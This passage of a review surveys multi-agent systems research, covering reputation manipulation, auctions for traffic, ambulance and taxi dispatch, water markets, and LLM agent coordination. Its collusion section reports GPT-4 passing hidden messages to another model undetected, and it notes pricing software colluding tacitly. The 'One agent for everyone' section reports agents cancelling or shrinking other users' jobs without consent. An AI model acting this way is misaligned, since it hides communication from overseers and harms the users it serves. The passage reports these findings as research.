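| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues identified the suspected groups by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer's account. This evidence is indirect, because a business that sets up accounts for unrelated customers could leave the same trace. The study also doesn't show that anyone lost money by relying on a false rating. ERC-8004's designers never meant the plain average to be a trust score and expected other services to filter the ratings, but the researchers found that no such services existed yet. They recommend fixed rating scales, medians instead of averages, proof of a transaction,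 and a limit on the influence of each funding source.

Ramji and colleagues measure trust using payments rather than ratings. Suppose the café already buys milk from a dairy. A bakery and a hotel also buy from the dairy, and both buy beans from a roaster that is new to the café. In their method, trust flows from the café through the dairy, then through the bakery and the hotel, to the roaster, and the payments at each step limit how much trust can pass.

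A roaster that invents customers can have them pay it any amount, because it keeps the money. But to connect them to the café, it must also have them buy from the dairy, and it doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that such an attacker's score can't exceed what it spends at the café's existing suppliers, however many identities it creates. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payment authorisation.

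The method was tested on 813 buyers in the largest marketplace for AI agents. The table shows how often each ranking put the buyer's actual next supplier first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking by | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
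| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Payment flow, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The payment method was about as accurate as counting shared customers and 23 times as expensive to manipulate, but it protects individual buyers less well. An attacker could spend 291 dollars to rank first for the largest buyer, which had spent 12,612 dollars.

The accuracy figures measure whether the ranking predicts a purchase, not whether the buyer was satisfied. A payment in advance looks the same in the data whether or not the supplier delivers. The security proof assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker, so it doesn't cover a supplier that serves people well for a year and then cheats them. New suppliers have no score until a connected customer tries them. New buyers have no connections, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that they start with a list of approved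 suppliers.

### What an identity should identify

An agent's record is useful only if it describes whoever will carry out the next agreement. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings belong to the token, so a fraudster could buy a token with a good record. An owner can also keep the token and replace the language model behind it. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes a verifiable link between user, code and responsibility as a problem that existing research has not fully solved.

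Liu would attach reputation to the person behind the agents, because agents are easy to replace. This fits existing law. Since the 1990s, American statutes have attributed the acts of automated agents to the people who deploy them, and a 2024 United Nations model law does the same for autonomous systems. A person could still operate under several names. Liu expects people to avoid this because they would lose their accumulated reputation, but that deters only people whose reputation is good.

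Newcomers could also bring references. FIRE, an older trust model that Liu discusses, includes certified reputation, in which an agent carries signed statements from earlier partners. A roaster entering a new marketplace could show these to the café before its first sale there. It would leave out the bad ones, so the café should treat the statements as evidence that the roaster can deliver, not as a measure of how often it does.

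A verified identity doesn't help if someone else takes control of the agent. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker can compromise existing agents instead of creating new ones. The café would then be dealing with a real roaster's agent that had earned its record honestly. Escrow or a cap on the size of the order would still limit the loss, because neither depends on the record to predict how the agent will behave.

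## Applications and what they measured

One aim of the European research network was to move its methods into industry, according to Ossowski's preface to the handbook. Any test of an application must compare it fairly with the system it would replace. If the methods are meant for open systems, at least some of the agents in the test should also belong to people the designer doesn't control.

### Bidding to cross an intersection

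In 2008, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone published a scheme for intersections without traffic lights where every car drives itself. Each car's agent asks an agent called the intersection manager for a reservation. The manager simulates the car's path and grants the request unless the path conflicts with an earlier reservation. In simulations with balanced traffic, delays were far shorter than with traffic lights.

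This scheme serves cars in the order they ask, so a driver late for a meeting gets no priority over one in no hurry. Vasirani and Ossowski (2012), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, replaced the queue with an auction. They divided the intersection into small squares and sold the use of each square at each moment. A car needs a series of these slots to cross, so the intersection manager runs a combinatorial auction, in which buyers bid for bundles of items.

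The manager collects bids for one second, then spends another second searching for the set of compatible bids with the highest total value. The search is partly random because an exact method could take too long. It came within 5% of the best result of a 100-second search at least 96% of the time. A driver who is running late can bid for a later slot, but can't lower the bid. This rule stops drivers from blocking a slot with a high bid and then buying it cheaply.

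The researchers simulated up to 832 cars arriving over 30 minutes. Most bids were around 100 cents, but a few drivers had between 10 and 10,000 cents to spend. Delays fell clearly as bids rose from 100 to 150 cents, and levelled off above 1,000. High bidders typically waited about 30% less than low bidders. Even the richest driver was delayed somewhat, because a car can't pass slower cars in front of it.

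The average delay under the auction matched that under first come, first served in light traffic and was longer in heavy traffic. If one driver bids 300 cents for slots that three others could share, and each of those three bids 90, the first driver wins because 300 exceeds their combined 270. One car then crosses while three slow down and try again. The manager rejected up to four times as many requests under the auction as under first come, first served.

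Winners pay what they bid, so drivers have a reason to bid less than a slot is worth to them. Vasirani and Ossowski accept this because the standard payment rule that rewards honest bids would take too long to compute. They argue that underbidding affects only the manager's revenue. But if some drivers underbid more than others, a slot may also go to a driver who values it less.

### Prices across a city

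With many intersections, the managers can also use prices to influence which way drivers go. Each manager sets a price for every road that leads into its intersection and keeps updating it:

p′ = max[d, p + p × z/s]

Here p is the current price, d is the minimum price and s is the supply, the number of cars the manager is willing to serve from that road. Excess demand, z, is the number of cars that want to cross minus s. If the price is 10 cents, the supply is 20 and 26 cars want to cross, then z is 6 and the new price is 10 + 10 × 6/20 = 13 cents. If demand then drops to 10 cars, the price falls to 6.5 cents. The managers set s at half the number of cars at which traffic flows best, so the price starts to rise well before a jam.

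Vasirani and Ossowski set the minimum price at zero because they wanted quiet roads to be free. But the published rule can never raise a price from zero, and their procedure starts every price there. Prices did move in the simulation, so the program must have differed from the published rule. A small positive minimum would solve the problem.

They tested the prices on a simplified road network of Madrid, where more than 11,000 cars set out within 50 minutes. Each driver chose among ten routes by weighing the price against the travel time on an empty road, and could change route on the way. In the comparison system, every intersection served cars in order of request and charged nothing. Pricing shortened the average trip for 30 of the 42 pairs of starting point and destination. The table shows the two largest reductions on busy journeys, the two largest increases, and an average weighted by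 the number of cars, calculated from the published figures.

| Average trip in minutes | First come, first served | With prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From point 6 to point 2 | 57.0 | 27.3 | −52% |
| From point 7 to point 3 | 56.4 | 31.7 | −44% |
| From point 3 to point 1 | 13.4 | 15.6 | +17% |
| From point 6 to point 7 | 13.7 | 16.6 | +21% |
| All journeys | 23.5 | 18.6 | −21% |

Some trips took longer because prices diverted cars from roads that were already flowing freely onto longer ones. The overall saving is large, but the comparison favours pricing because prices were the only information about congestion that any driver received. Drivers in the unpriced system took whichever route would be fastest on empty roads, however congested it was. Many real drivers already see live traffic reports, and a test against such drivers would show how much prices add.

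The researchers also combined the two ideas by using each road's price as the minimum bid in the auction. Billhardt and colleagues, who summarise this work, report that trips took slightly longer on average than with prices alone, though higher bidders again had shorter delays. As traffic grew, both versions did better than the unpriced system.

### Sending ambulances

The same review describes simulations of SUMMA112, the emergency service for the Madrid region. The service sent the nearest free ambulance to each patient in the order calls came in, and ambulances waited at hospitals between calls. The researchers tested two changes together.

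The first lets the service redirect ambulances already on their way. Suppose ambulance A is 4 minutes from the first patient and 5 from the second, while ambulance B is 6 minutes from the first and 15 from the second. Sending A to the first patient and B to the second takes 19 minutes in total. Switching them takes 11, although the first patient waits 2 minutes longer. The program looks for the lowest total whenever somebody calls or an ambulance becomes free. It uses an auction algorithm, but the bids are only steps in a calculation.

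The second change moves idle ambulances closer to likely emergencies. The program divides the region into zones, each containing the places nearest to one idle ambulance. It then moves each ambulance's waiting point to the centre of its zone, weighted towards places with more past emergencies, and repeats both steps 50 times.

The simulation used 29 ambulances and 1,609 life-threatening cases from ten days in 2009. Ambulances followed real roads, but the researchers left out traffic.

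| | Existing method | Both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach a patient | 11 min 45 s | 9 min 54 s |
| Patients reached within 14 minutes | 72.3% | 84.3% |
| Distance per ambulance per day | 95 km | 300 km |

The extra driving is a drawback, but avoiding it may mean buying more ambulances. With the new method, 21 ambulances achieved roughly the same average time as 29 with the old one. The comparison doesn't separate the two changes, so it doesn't show whether redirecting ambulances alone would bring much of the benefit with less driving.

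A related study covered heart attack patients who need angioplasty, a procedure to reopen a blocked artery. Treatment can start only when both the patient and a cardiology team have reached the hospital. If the patient can reach one hospital in 40 minutes but the team needs 55, a hospital that both can reach within 48 minutes is better, even though it is farther from the patient. The program assigns ambulances, hospitals and teams in three steps and revises these assignments as conditions change.

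The researchers compared this method with first come, first served in randomly generated cities of 50 by 50 kilometres. With two suitable hospitals, the delay to treatment was almost the same under both methods, and with fewer than 15, the average improvement was at most 15%. With many more hospitals, the average improvement reached 40% when patients arrived infrequently and 87% when they arrived frequently. The smaller gains are probably more realistic for regions where few hospitals offer the procedure.

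### Paying taxi drivers to swap customers

Unlike ambulance crews, self-employed taxi drivers may refuse a new assignment that pays less. Billhardt and colleagues therefore designed a system in which drivers must accept their first assignment but can decline any change to it. A mediator offers compensation for each change. Drivers who accept keep their original earnings even if the new job involves less driving, and receive the normal profit for each extra kilometre if it involves more.

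The simulation used Madrid taxi fares. A customer paid 2.40 euros plus 1.05 per kilometre, and driving cost the taxi 0.20 per kilometre, leaving a profit of 0.85 per kilometre. Suppose two customers each want a 5-kilometre ride, and the mediator asks taxis A and B to swap customers.

| | Taxi A | Taxi B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to original customer | 2 km | 7 km |
| Distance to new customer | 4 km | 3 km |
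| Earnings from original job | €6.25 | €5.25 |
| Earnings from new job | €5.85 | €6.05 |
| Compensation | Receives €2.10 | Pays €0.80 |
| Final earnings | €7.95 | €5.25 |

The swap saves 2 kilometres of driving but costs the mediator 1.30 euros. The mediator makes the swap only if it has collected enough from earlier changes, such as those that shorten the drive for every taxi involved, so it has to skip some swaps that would save distance. The researchers suggest that a city could subsidise the mediator to reduce emissions.

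The simulation ran 1,000 taxis for five hours in an area the size of central Madrid, with straight-line trips at a constant speed. The system was compared with two others. The first sent the nearest free taxi to each customer in order of request. The second, called "nearest match", did the same until customers outnumbered free taxis, then sent each free taxi to the nearest customer.

| Average wait in minutes | 2,000 customers an hour | 2,500 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
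|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1.9 | 39.0 | 75.3 | 148.0 |
| Nearest match | 1.9 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 49.0 |
| Swaps with compensation | 1.7 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement at busy times came from the nearest match, which needs no compensation and no agreement from drivers. Swaps helped most at 2,500 customers an hour, where they cut the remaining wait by 45% and raised the combined income of drivers and mediator by 79 euros per 1,000 customers, or about 8 cents a ride. With more customers, drivers earned slightly less than under the nearest match unless the mediator shared its income with them.

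The simulated drivers always accepted an offer that met the formula. A real driver might refuse a longer trip near the end of a shift, or resent paying 80 cents for a customer who happened to be closer.

### A market for water rights

The mWater project applied a wider range of the programme's methods. Spanish law allowed people to trade water rights only during droughts or other severe shortages, and they rarely did. Looser rules might let water go where it is more useful, but they could also cause disputes. *mWater, a Case Study for Modeling Virtual Markets*, by Garrido, Giret and colleagues, describes an electronic institution in which policymakers can test new rules before making them law.

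Suppose a farmer has more water than she needs this year. She first proves that she holds a water right, then registers it and enters the trading hall. There she can negotiate privately with a buyer or join one of several kinds of auction. If she agrees to sell to a fruit grower, the market's staff check that the deal complies with the region's water plan, and she and the grower sign a contract.

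A village downstream may later complain that the fruit grower is taking too much water. The village and the grower can negotiate, with or without a mediator. If that fails, either can ask for arbitration, in which a jury makes a binding decision. Botti, Garrido and colleagues (2011), in *mWater prototype review*, explain that the software can't block every violation, because some can't be observed directly. It therefore lets agents break certain rules and relies on those affected to complain. The market's staff agent also uses traders' past conduct to judge whom to trust and invite to a negotiation.

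A user of the simulator chooses the dates, the participants and the trading rules. The program reports the number of agreements and conflicts, the amount of water and money that changed hands, and scores for trust and satisfaction. In one published comparison, two sets of inputs produced similar numbers of agreements until May 2011, after which one produced more. The simulator can also show that one set works better in summer and another in winter.

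More agreements don't necessarily mean better use of water, since traders could pass the same right back and forth. The evaluation relied mainly on experts, who thought the simulator represented the rules, institutions and water users well and called it promising for testing changes in the law. But some of the agents' decisions were random, and Botti and colleagues don't compare the simulated trades with those in a real market. Spain had too few trades for such a comparison, though the countries they cite as successful examples, such as Chile and Australia, might have had enough. Farmers and other water users had not yet taken part.

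### Call centres and airlines

In another of the programme's applications, agents help call-centre staff by arguing from past cases. Suppose a customer's laptop keeps losing its wireless connection. One operator's agent finds an earlier case in which new driver software solved the problem, and recommends installing that software. Another agent replies with a similar case in which the new software didn't help, or points out that the laptop in the earlier case had a different operating system. The agents continue until one recommendation survives the objections.

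A company can test such a system on old cases with known solutions by comparing the agents' choices with those of a simple majority vote. This would measure whether the recommendations are correct, but the company would need a trial with live calls to find out whether customers get help sooner. The operators' agents all serve the same company, so none of them gains by misleading the others.

ANTE, which turns contracts into norms, has been applied to business and to airlines. In business, firms' agents use trust estimates to choose partners. In airlines, agents responsible for aircraft, crews and passengers negotiate a new plan when something disrupts a flight. These agents work for the same airline but have different priorities, since the cheapest plan for the aircraft may leave passengers stranded. Clear evidence that ANTE or the call-centre system stayed in use is hard to find.

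### Use outside the laboratory

MASFIT, which lets software agents bid in several fish auctions at once, came closer to commercial use. Its partners included the Catalan government, three ports and AUTEC, which supplied the auction houses' equipment. Noriega reports in *Fencing the Open Fields* (2006) that the system worked and that users were testing it, but that commercial deployment depended on whether it suited AUTEC's business model. There is no clear evidence that the system went into lasting commercial use.

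MASFIT could admit any buyer who signed a contract and provided a financial guarantee. The guarantee mattered because the auction house had to pay the seller even if the buyer defaulted. Each buyer could use an agent of any design, or one supplied by AUTEC, and practise on data from past auctions. AUTEC also enforced the market's rules, which could conflict with its role as a supplier of agents to some traders.

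The clearest case of long-term use is Compranet, the Mexican federal government's online purchasing system. The government built a prototype in 1995, began introducing the system in 1996 and had it fully working by about 2002. The law required federal agencies to use it for all purchases. Agencies publish calls for bids, suppliers submit offers electronically, and the system enforces the deadlines and keeps copies for appeals and audits.

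Compranet doesn't need software agents. Noriega still counts it as an electronic institution, and notes that some suppliers used agents to look for suitable contracts. Its history supports the idea of putting rules into shared software, but provides little evidence about agents that negotiate for their owners. Compranet began a decade before the agreement technologies programme. The government could legally require agencies to join, an advantage that a new marketplace for agents would lack.

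### How open the systems were

| Application | Who decides for the agents | Kind of test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Drivers choose bids and routes | Simulation | First come, first served |
| Ambulances | One emergency service | Simulation with real patient data | The service's existing method |
| Taxis | Drivers can refuse swaps | Simulation | Two simpler methods |
| mWater | Water users choose trades | Simulation and expert opinion | Other rules in the same simulator |
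| MASFIT | Buyers bring their own agents | Tests with users | No published figures |
| Compranet | People, with agents optional | Daily use | No published figures |

The ambulance study has the most realistic data, but it tests a closed system in which one organisation gives the orders. Billhardt and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the methods only "simulate" interactions among independent agents, and that using a market was sometimes just a design choice. A central program that found the same assignments would have reached patients equally fast, so the study is better evidence for improved assignment methods than for computing by agreement.

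The intersection and taxi systems are more open in design because drivers have their own interests, but in the tests the researchers programmed every driver. Drivers at the intersections bid at random instead of seeking the lowest winning bid, and every taxi driver was honest about the job. MASFIT comes closest to an open system with outside agents, but it has no published figures on prices, costs or attempts to cheat.

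A real taxi driver may also work for a competing service. Billhardt and colleagues warn that take-it-or-leave-it offers may fail when users have such alternatives. Suppose the mediator offers taxi B a closer customer if the driver pays 80 cents, while another app offers the same driver a nearby ride at no charge. The formula compares the new job only with the old one, so the mediator could lose the driver even though the offer was fair under its rules.

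## Relation to other research on multi-agent systems

Research on multi-agent systems divides by who controls the agents, as the ambulance and taxi systems did, and by whether the agents' interests coincide.

The earliest researchers assumed one designer and a shared goal. Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, recalls that the original metaphor was a team of experts solving a problem that none could solve alone. Researchers called this cooperative distributed problem solving. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, describes the Knowledge Sharing Effort, an American project from around 1990 that tried to let separately built systems share knowledge. Its researchers concluded that the systems needed three languages, one each for writing down knowledge, defining terms and exchanging messages. As researchers turned to open systems, they borrowed from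 economics.

| Approach | Who builds the agents | Their interests | What the researcher designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed problem solving | One designer | Shared | The agents and their interaction |
| Mechanism design | Anyone | Different, but described by a model | Rules that make selfish choices add up to a good result |
| Agreement technologies | Anyone | Possibly different and unknown | Explicit rules that agents can read, use and sometimes change |
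| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Usually one designer | Shared, mixed or opposed | Rewards and training |

### One parcel and three trucks

Suppose a pharmacy wants to send a box of vaccines to a clinic, and three trucks are already heading that way. The detour would cost truck A 40 euros, truck B 55 and truck C 70. Only a truck's own agent knows its route, and therefore what the detour would cost.

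If one haulier owns all three trucks, the agents have no reason to lie about their costs, and A takes the box. But with 100 trucks and 1,000 parcels, complete cost reports would contain 100,000 figures, and many would change whenever a truck accepted a parcel. Billhardt and colleagues explain that in distributed problem solving, agents should exchange just enough information for each to make good local decisions.

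If three hauliers own the trucks and the winner is paid its own bid, A might bid 54 euros instead of its true cost of 40. Researchers in mechanism design look for rules under which bidders do best by bidding their true costs. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid, so A bids 40 euros and receives 55. Bidding 50 wouldn't raise its pay, and bidding 60 would lose it the job. If B, whose cost is 55 euros, bid 35 to win, it would receive 40 and lose 15. Dignum and Dignum also use parcel delivery to illustrate the strengths of auctions. Trucks can join or leave easily, and each agent can calculate its costs in its own way, for instance by considering where new parcels usually appear.

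The second-price auction rewards honesty only if price is all that matters, the bidders act alone and the winner delivers. Agreement technologies deal with cases where these assumptions fail. The vaccines must stay cold, so the agents first have to agree on what "refrigerated" means. The pharmacy might then pay B 60 euros because B can supply a temperature log and A can't. B's promise becomes a commitment with a penalty for breaking it, and the outcome goes on B's record. If small hauliers keep missing auctions that close within a minute, the members can vote to keep auctions open longer. The rules can include an auction, so the two approaches overlap. But the proof that honest bidding is the best strategy no longer applies once the agents also bargain over quality and penalties.

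Better design can't prevent every failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed that no procedure can guarantee efficient trade between a buyer and a seller when neither knows how much the other values the goods. If the detour costs A 40 euros and the pharmacy would pay up to 45, both could gain, but each may hold out for a better price and lose the deal. This failure comes from the agents' incentives, so more capable agents won't necessarily avoid it.

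### Training agents to cooperate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error alongside other learning agents. The trucks could practise on millions of simulated deliveries, with a reward for each parcel that arrives on time. They might learn to wait near a wholesaler in the early morning, which a designer might never have thought of. But if the trucks share one reward, a late parcel lowers it for all three, and each agent has to work out whether it caused the delay, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

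Agents trained on different conventions can also fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pairs failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. A road authority could resolve the conflict by publishing a single rule, if both models followed it despite their training.

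Cooperative AI, a newer field, studies how to build AI systems that help people, other AI systems or both to cooperate. Some researchers train agents to reward each other for helpful actions or to avoid unequal outcomes. Hammond and colleagues reported in early 2025 that methods based on such rewards had not yet transferred to language-model agents or to real-world settings. They also warn that a method is unlikely to help if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm, since independent firms build their agents as they like. Agreement technologies also assume that agents are built independently.

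Other work in cooperative AI drops the assumption that agents can't inspect each other's workings. Because agents are programs, the pharmacy's agent could in principle read the code of a haulier's agent, or run a copy of it, to find out whether it would deliver after being paid. In theory this would prevent many failures of trust, but it has no practical applications yet. A haulier would also have to reveal figures it has good reason to hide, such as the lowest price it would accept.

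### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict means agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Collusion means agents cooperate where they ought to compete.

Shared rules are a natural remedy for miscoordination. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a case close to miscoordination. Nine agents each had to send a job to resource A, which could complete six, or resource B, which could complete two. They saw a record showing that A had just served a request. In all 24 runs of one test with a Haiku model, every agent chose A, so six jobs succeeded instead of eight. The agents had identical instructions and couldn't see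 each other's choices, so further evidence about A would not have helped them split up. A rule that numbered the agents and sent the seventh and eighth to B would have solved the problem.

For conflict, the programme offers negotiation, quotas, monitoring and sanctions. Agents left to themselves often fail. In the GovSim benchmark, language-model agents share a resource such as a lake of fish, and even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. But sanctions require somebody with the power to impose them. A marketplace has that power over its members, but perhaps nobody has it over rival states. Commitments can also make a conflict worse, because an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Ransomware, for example, becomes more effective if the hacker can guarantee to restore the files after payment.

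The tools for reaching agreements may do more harm than good when agents can collude. In the vaccine auction, B could stay out so that A was paid C's bid of 70 euros instead of 55, and A and B could share the extra 15. A record of commitments and a reputation for keeping them would help such a cartel last. Some agents can collude without communicating. When German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. If agents do communicate, an operator who inspects their messages may still miss a deal. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected in 26% of attempts. The governance graph reduced collusion by fining firms for suspicious conduct, which didn't require finding an agreement between them.

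### One agent for everyone

Another option is to have fewer agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several users shared something that couldn't satisfy them all. In some runs, a single coordinator agent received every request. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The table shows how close the results came to the best possible outcome in three of the four settings.

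| | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a budget for AI use | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients who need urgent appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

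Many agents in the larger research teams did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank each other's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group score can hide that one user's agent cancelled another user's work.

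The coordinator solves the problem by turning it back into distributed problem solving. This suits colleagues who are willing to tell one agent everything, but a shop and a wholesaler would be unlikely to give a shared agent their price limits unless they trusted whoever ran it.

The separate agents also had few rules for dividing the resource. When the researchers told the programmers' agents which changes mattered most, and had a lead agent drop the last one, the teams reached 97% of the best outcome, more than the coordinator did. At the clinic, three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%. One was to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit. The coordinator might have improved with the same instructions.

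In food and travel orders, the agent that placed the order nearly always received the user's request, but had it in view when it paid in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues tested several remedies by rerunning Opus 5's failed orders. The agents followed the request in 46% of plain reruns and in 47% of reruns where only a lead agent could pay. The most effective remedy was to have the platform block payment until the agent had read its messages, which raised the share to 73%.

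### The programme after 2013

The conference on agreement technologies met again in Beijing in 2013. From 2015 it met with EUMAS, the European conference on multi-agent systems, in Athens, Valencia, Évry and Bergen. The seventh conference, in 2020, appears to have been the last under that name, while EUMAS continued.

The programme's ambitions also became more modest. In 2018, Billhardt and colleagues described agreement technologies as a "sandbox" of methods from which a designer picks those that suit the application. A designer can do this without accepting the original claim that the five areas belong together.

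The founders of agreement technologies moved on to related questions. Sierra worked on calculating how well norms serve human values. Noriega and d'Inverno turned to online communities where people and software take part under common rules, like the music lessons on PeerFlow. Wooldridge, Luck and Botti later criticized how other researchers were building language-model agents.

### The charge of reinvention

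Botti, who co-wrote *Agreement Computing*, argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. In one of IBM's examples, an agentic system saves energy in a house by coordinating a thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. A language model that divides a task among helper agents likewise resembles older forms of hierarchical planning. Botti fears that developers who don't know the earlier research will repeat its mistakes.

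La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), who include Wooldridge and Luck, make a more specific complaint in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. They reviewed about 110 papers and found that most systems present the world to the agents as text. They also object that agents often run in a fixed sequence, which avoids the problem of handling new data that arrives while an agent is busy, and that developers train the models alone instead of with other agents. Some so-called multi-agent systems just combine several models' answers by majority vote. Dignum and Dignum list ten established concepts and judge that current systems lack or rarely use six, including negotiation, norms and reputation. They also admit that their field failed to communicate its work.

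These criticisms apply to some systems much more than to others. Wooldridge's example of a successful multi-agent application is DeepMind's co-Scientist, which he says is structured exactly as researchers envisaged decades ago. It has one owner and one goal, as do many other groups of language-model agents, including those that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Such agents can still coordinate badly, but their owner has little reason to give them contracts or reputations, and the smart house doesn't need these either.

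The charge that recent projects ignore older work is stronger where agents have different owners. ERC-8004, the public register of agents, left other services to filter out false ratings, even though researchers had studied the problem for years. But the governance graph for the Cournot market builds on earlier work on electronic institutions, and Paliskara and colleagues cite textbooks and surveys from before language models.

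*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) accepts that the classical theory is rigorous but argues that it needs extending. A language model brings tendencies from its training into every group, and these interact with the social situation. For example, the groups that settled on shared names developed preferences that the same agents didn't show alone. A designer who writes agents' preferences by hand at least knows what they are at the start.

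### How much natural language replaces

One argument against the older tools is that they take a lot of work to maintain. Bădică and colleagues describe traditional knowledge-based systems as brittle, because they fail on questions outside their rules and people must add most new rules by hand. Botti concedes that a language model can break down an arbitrary instruction, while a traditional agent has only a fixed library of plans. He adds that platforms for building the older agents developed very slowly. The short record of deployments suggests that few organisations adopted the programme's tools. If agents can read a haulier's terms in English, a formal vocabulary may seem unnecessary.

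Dignum and Dignum give an example of what could go wrong. A person who wants to avoid a visitor has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should look up the time, not ask the visitor and explain who wants to know. Older agent languages have separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and for asking it to find out. A language-model agent could add "only if you already know", and the host's agent would probably understand. The advantage of the formal message is that every program that follows the standard has to treat it the same way.

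The older languages didn't solve the problem of meaning either. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that they provided no way to align two different ontologies. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) warns that agents coordinating in ordinary language can gradually come to differ in what they mean and in what they think has happened.

The clinic experiment suggests that understanding is no longer the main obstacle for some models. In the harder scenarios, facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed such a patient, some agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, but the team still hadn't made the booking. Instructions in plain English fixed most of this, without an ontology or a logic of obligation. But for food and travel orders, written house rules improved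 the Claude teams and still left them well below the coordinator, and the check before payment helped much more than a plain rerun. A designer of electronic institutions would have put that check in the protocol.

Agents still need protocols, and developers adopt lightweight ones. Wooldridge notes that MCP and A2A are spreading rapidly. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes standard protocols as a prerequisite for reliable cooperation as systems grow.

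Agora, a protocol from 2024, combines the two approaches. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), agents begin by negotiating in natural language. Once they know what they need, they write a Protocol Document that fixes the form and meaning of their messages for a particular task. They can then generate an ordinary program to handle repeated requests without calling a language model. The pharmacy and a haulier might discuss their first delivery in English, agree that "refrigerated" means 2 to 8 degrees, and leave later orders to the program.

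This is close to the 2011 proposal by Sierra and colleagues that programs write an explicit agreement while running and reuse it later. The language model does the work that made such agreements hard to specify. A Protocol Document would not show whether the haulier had kept the vaccines cold, so the pharmacy would still need a temperature log and a rule about who pays for spoiled vaccines.
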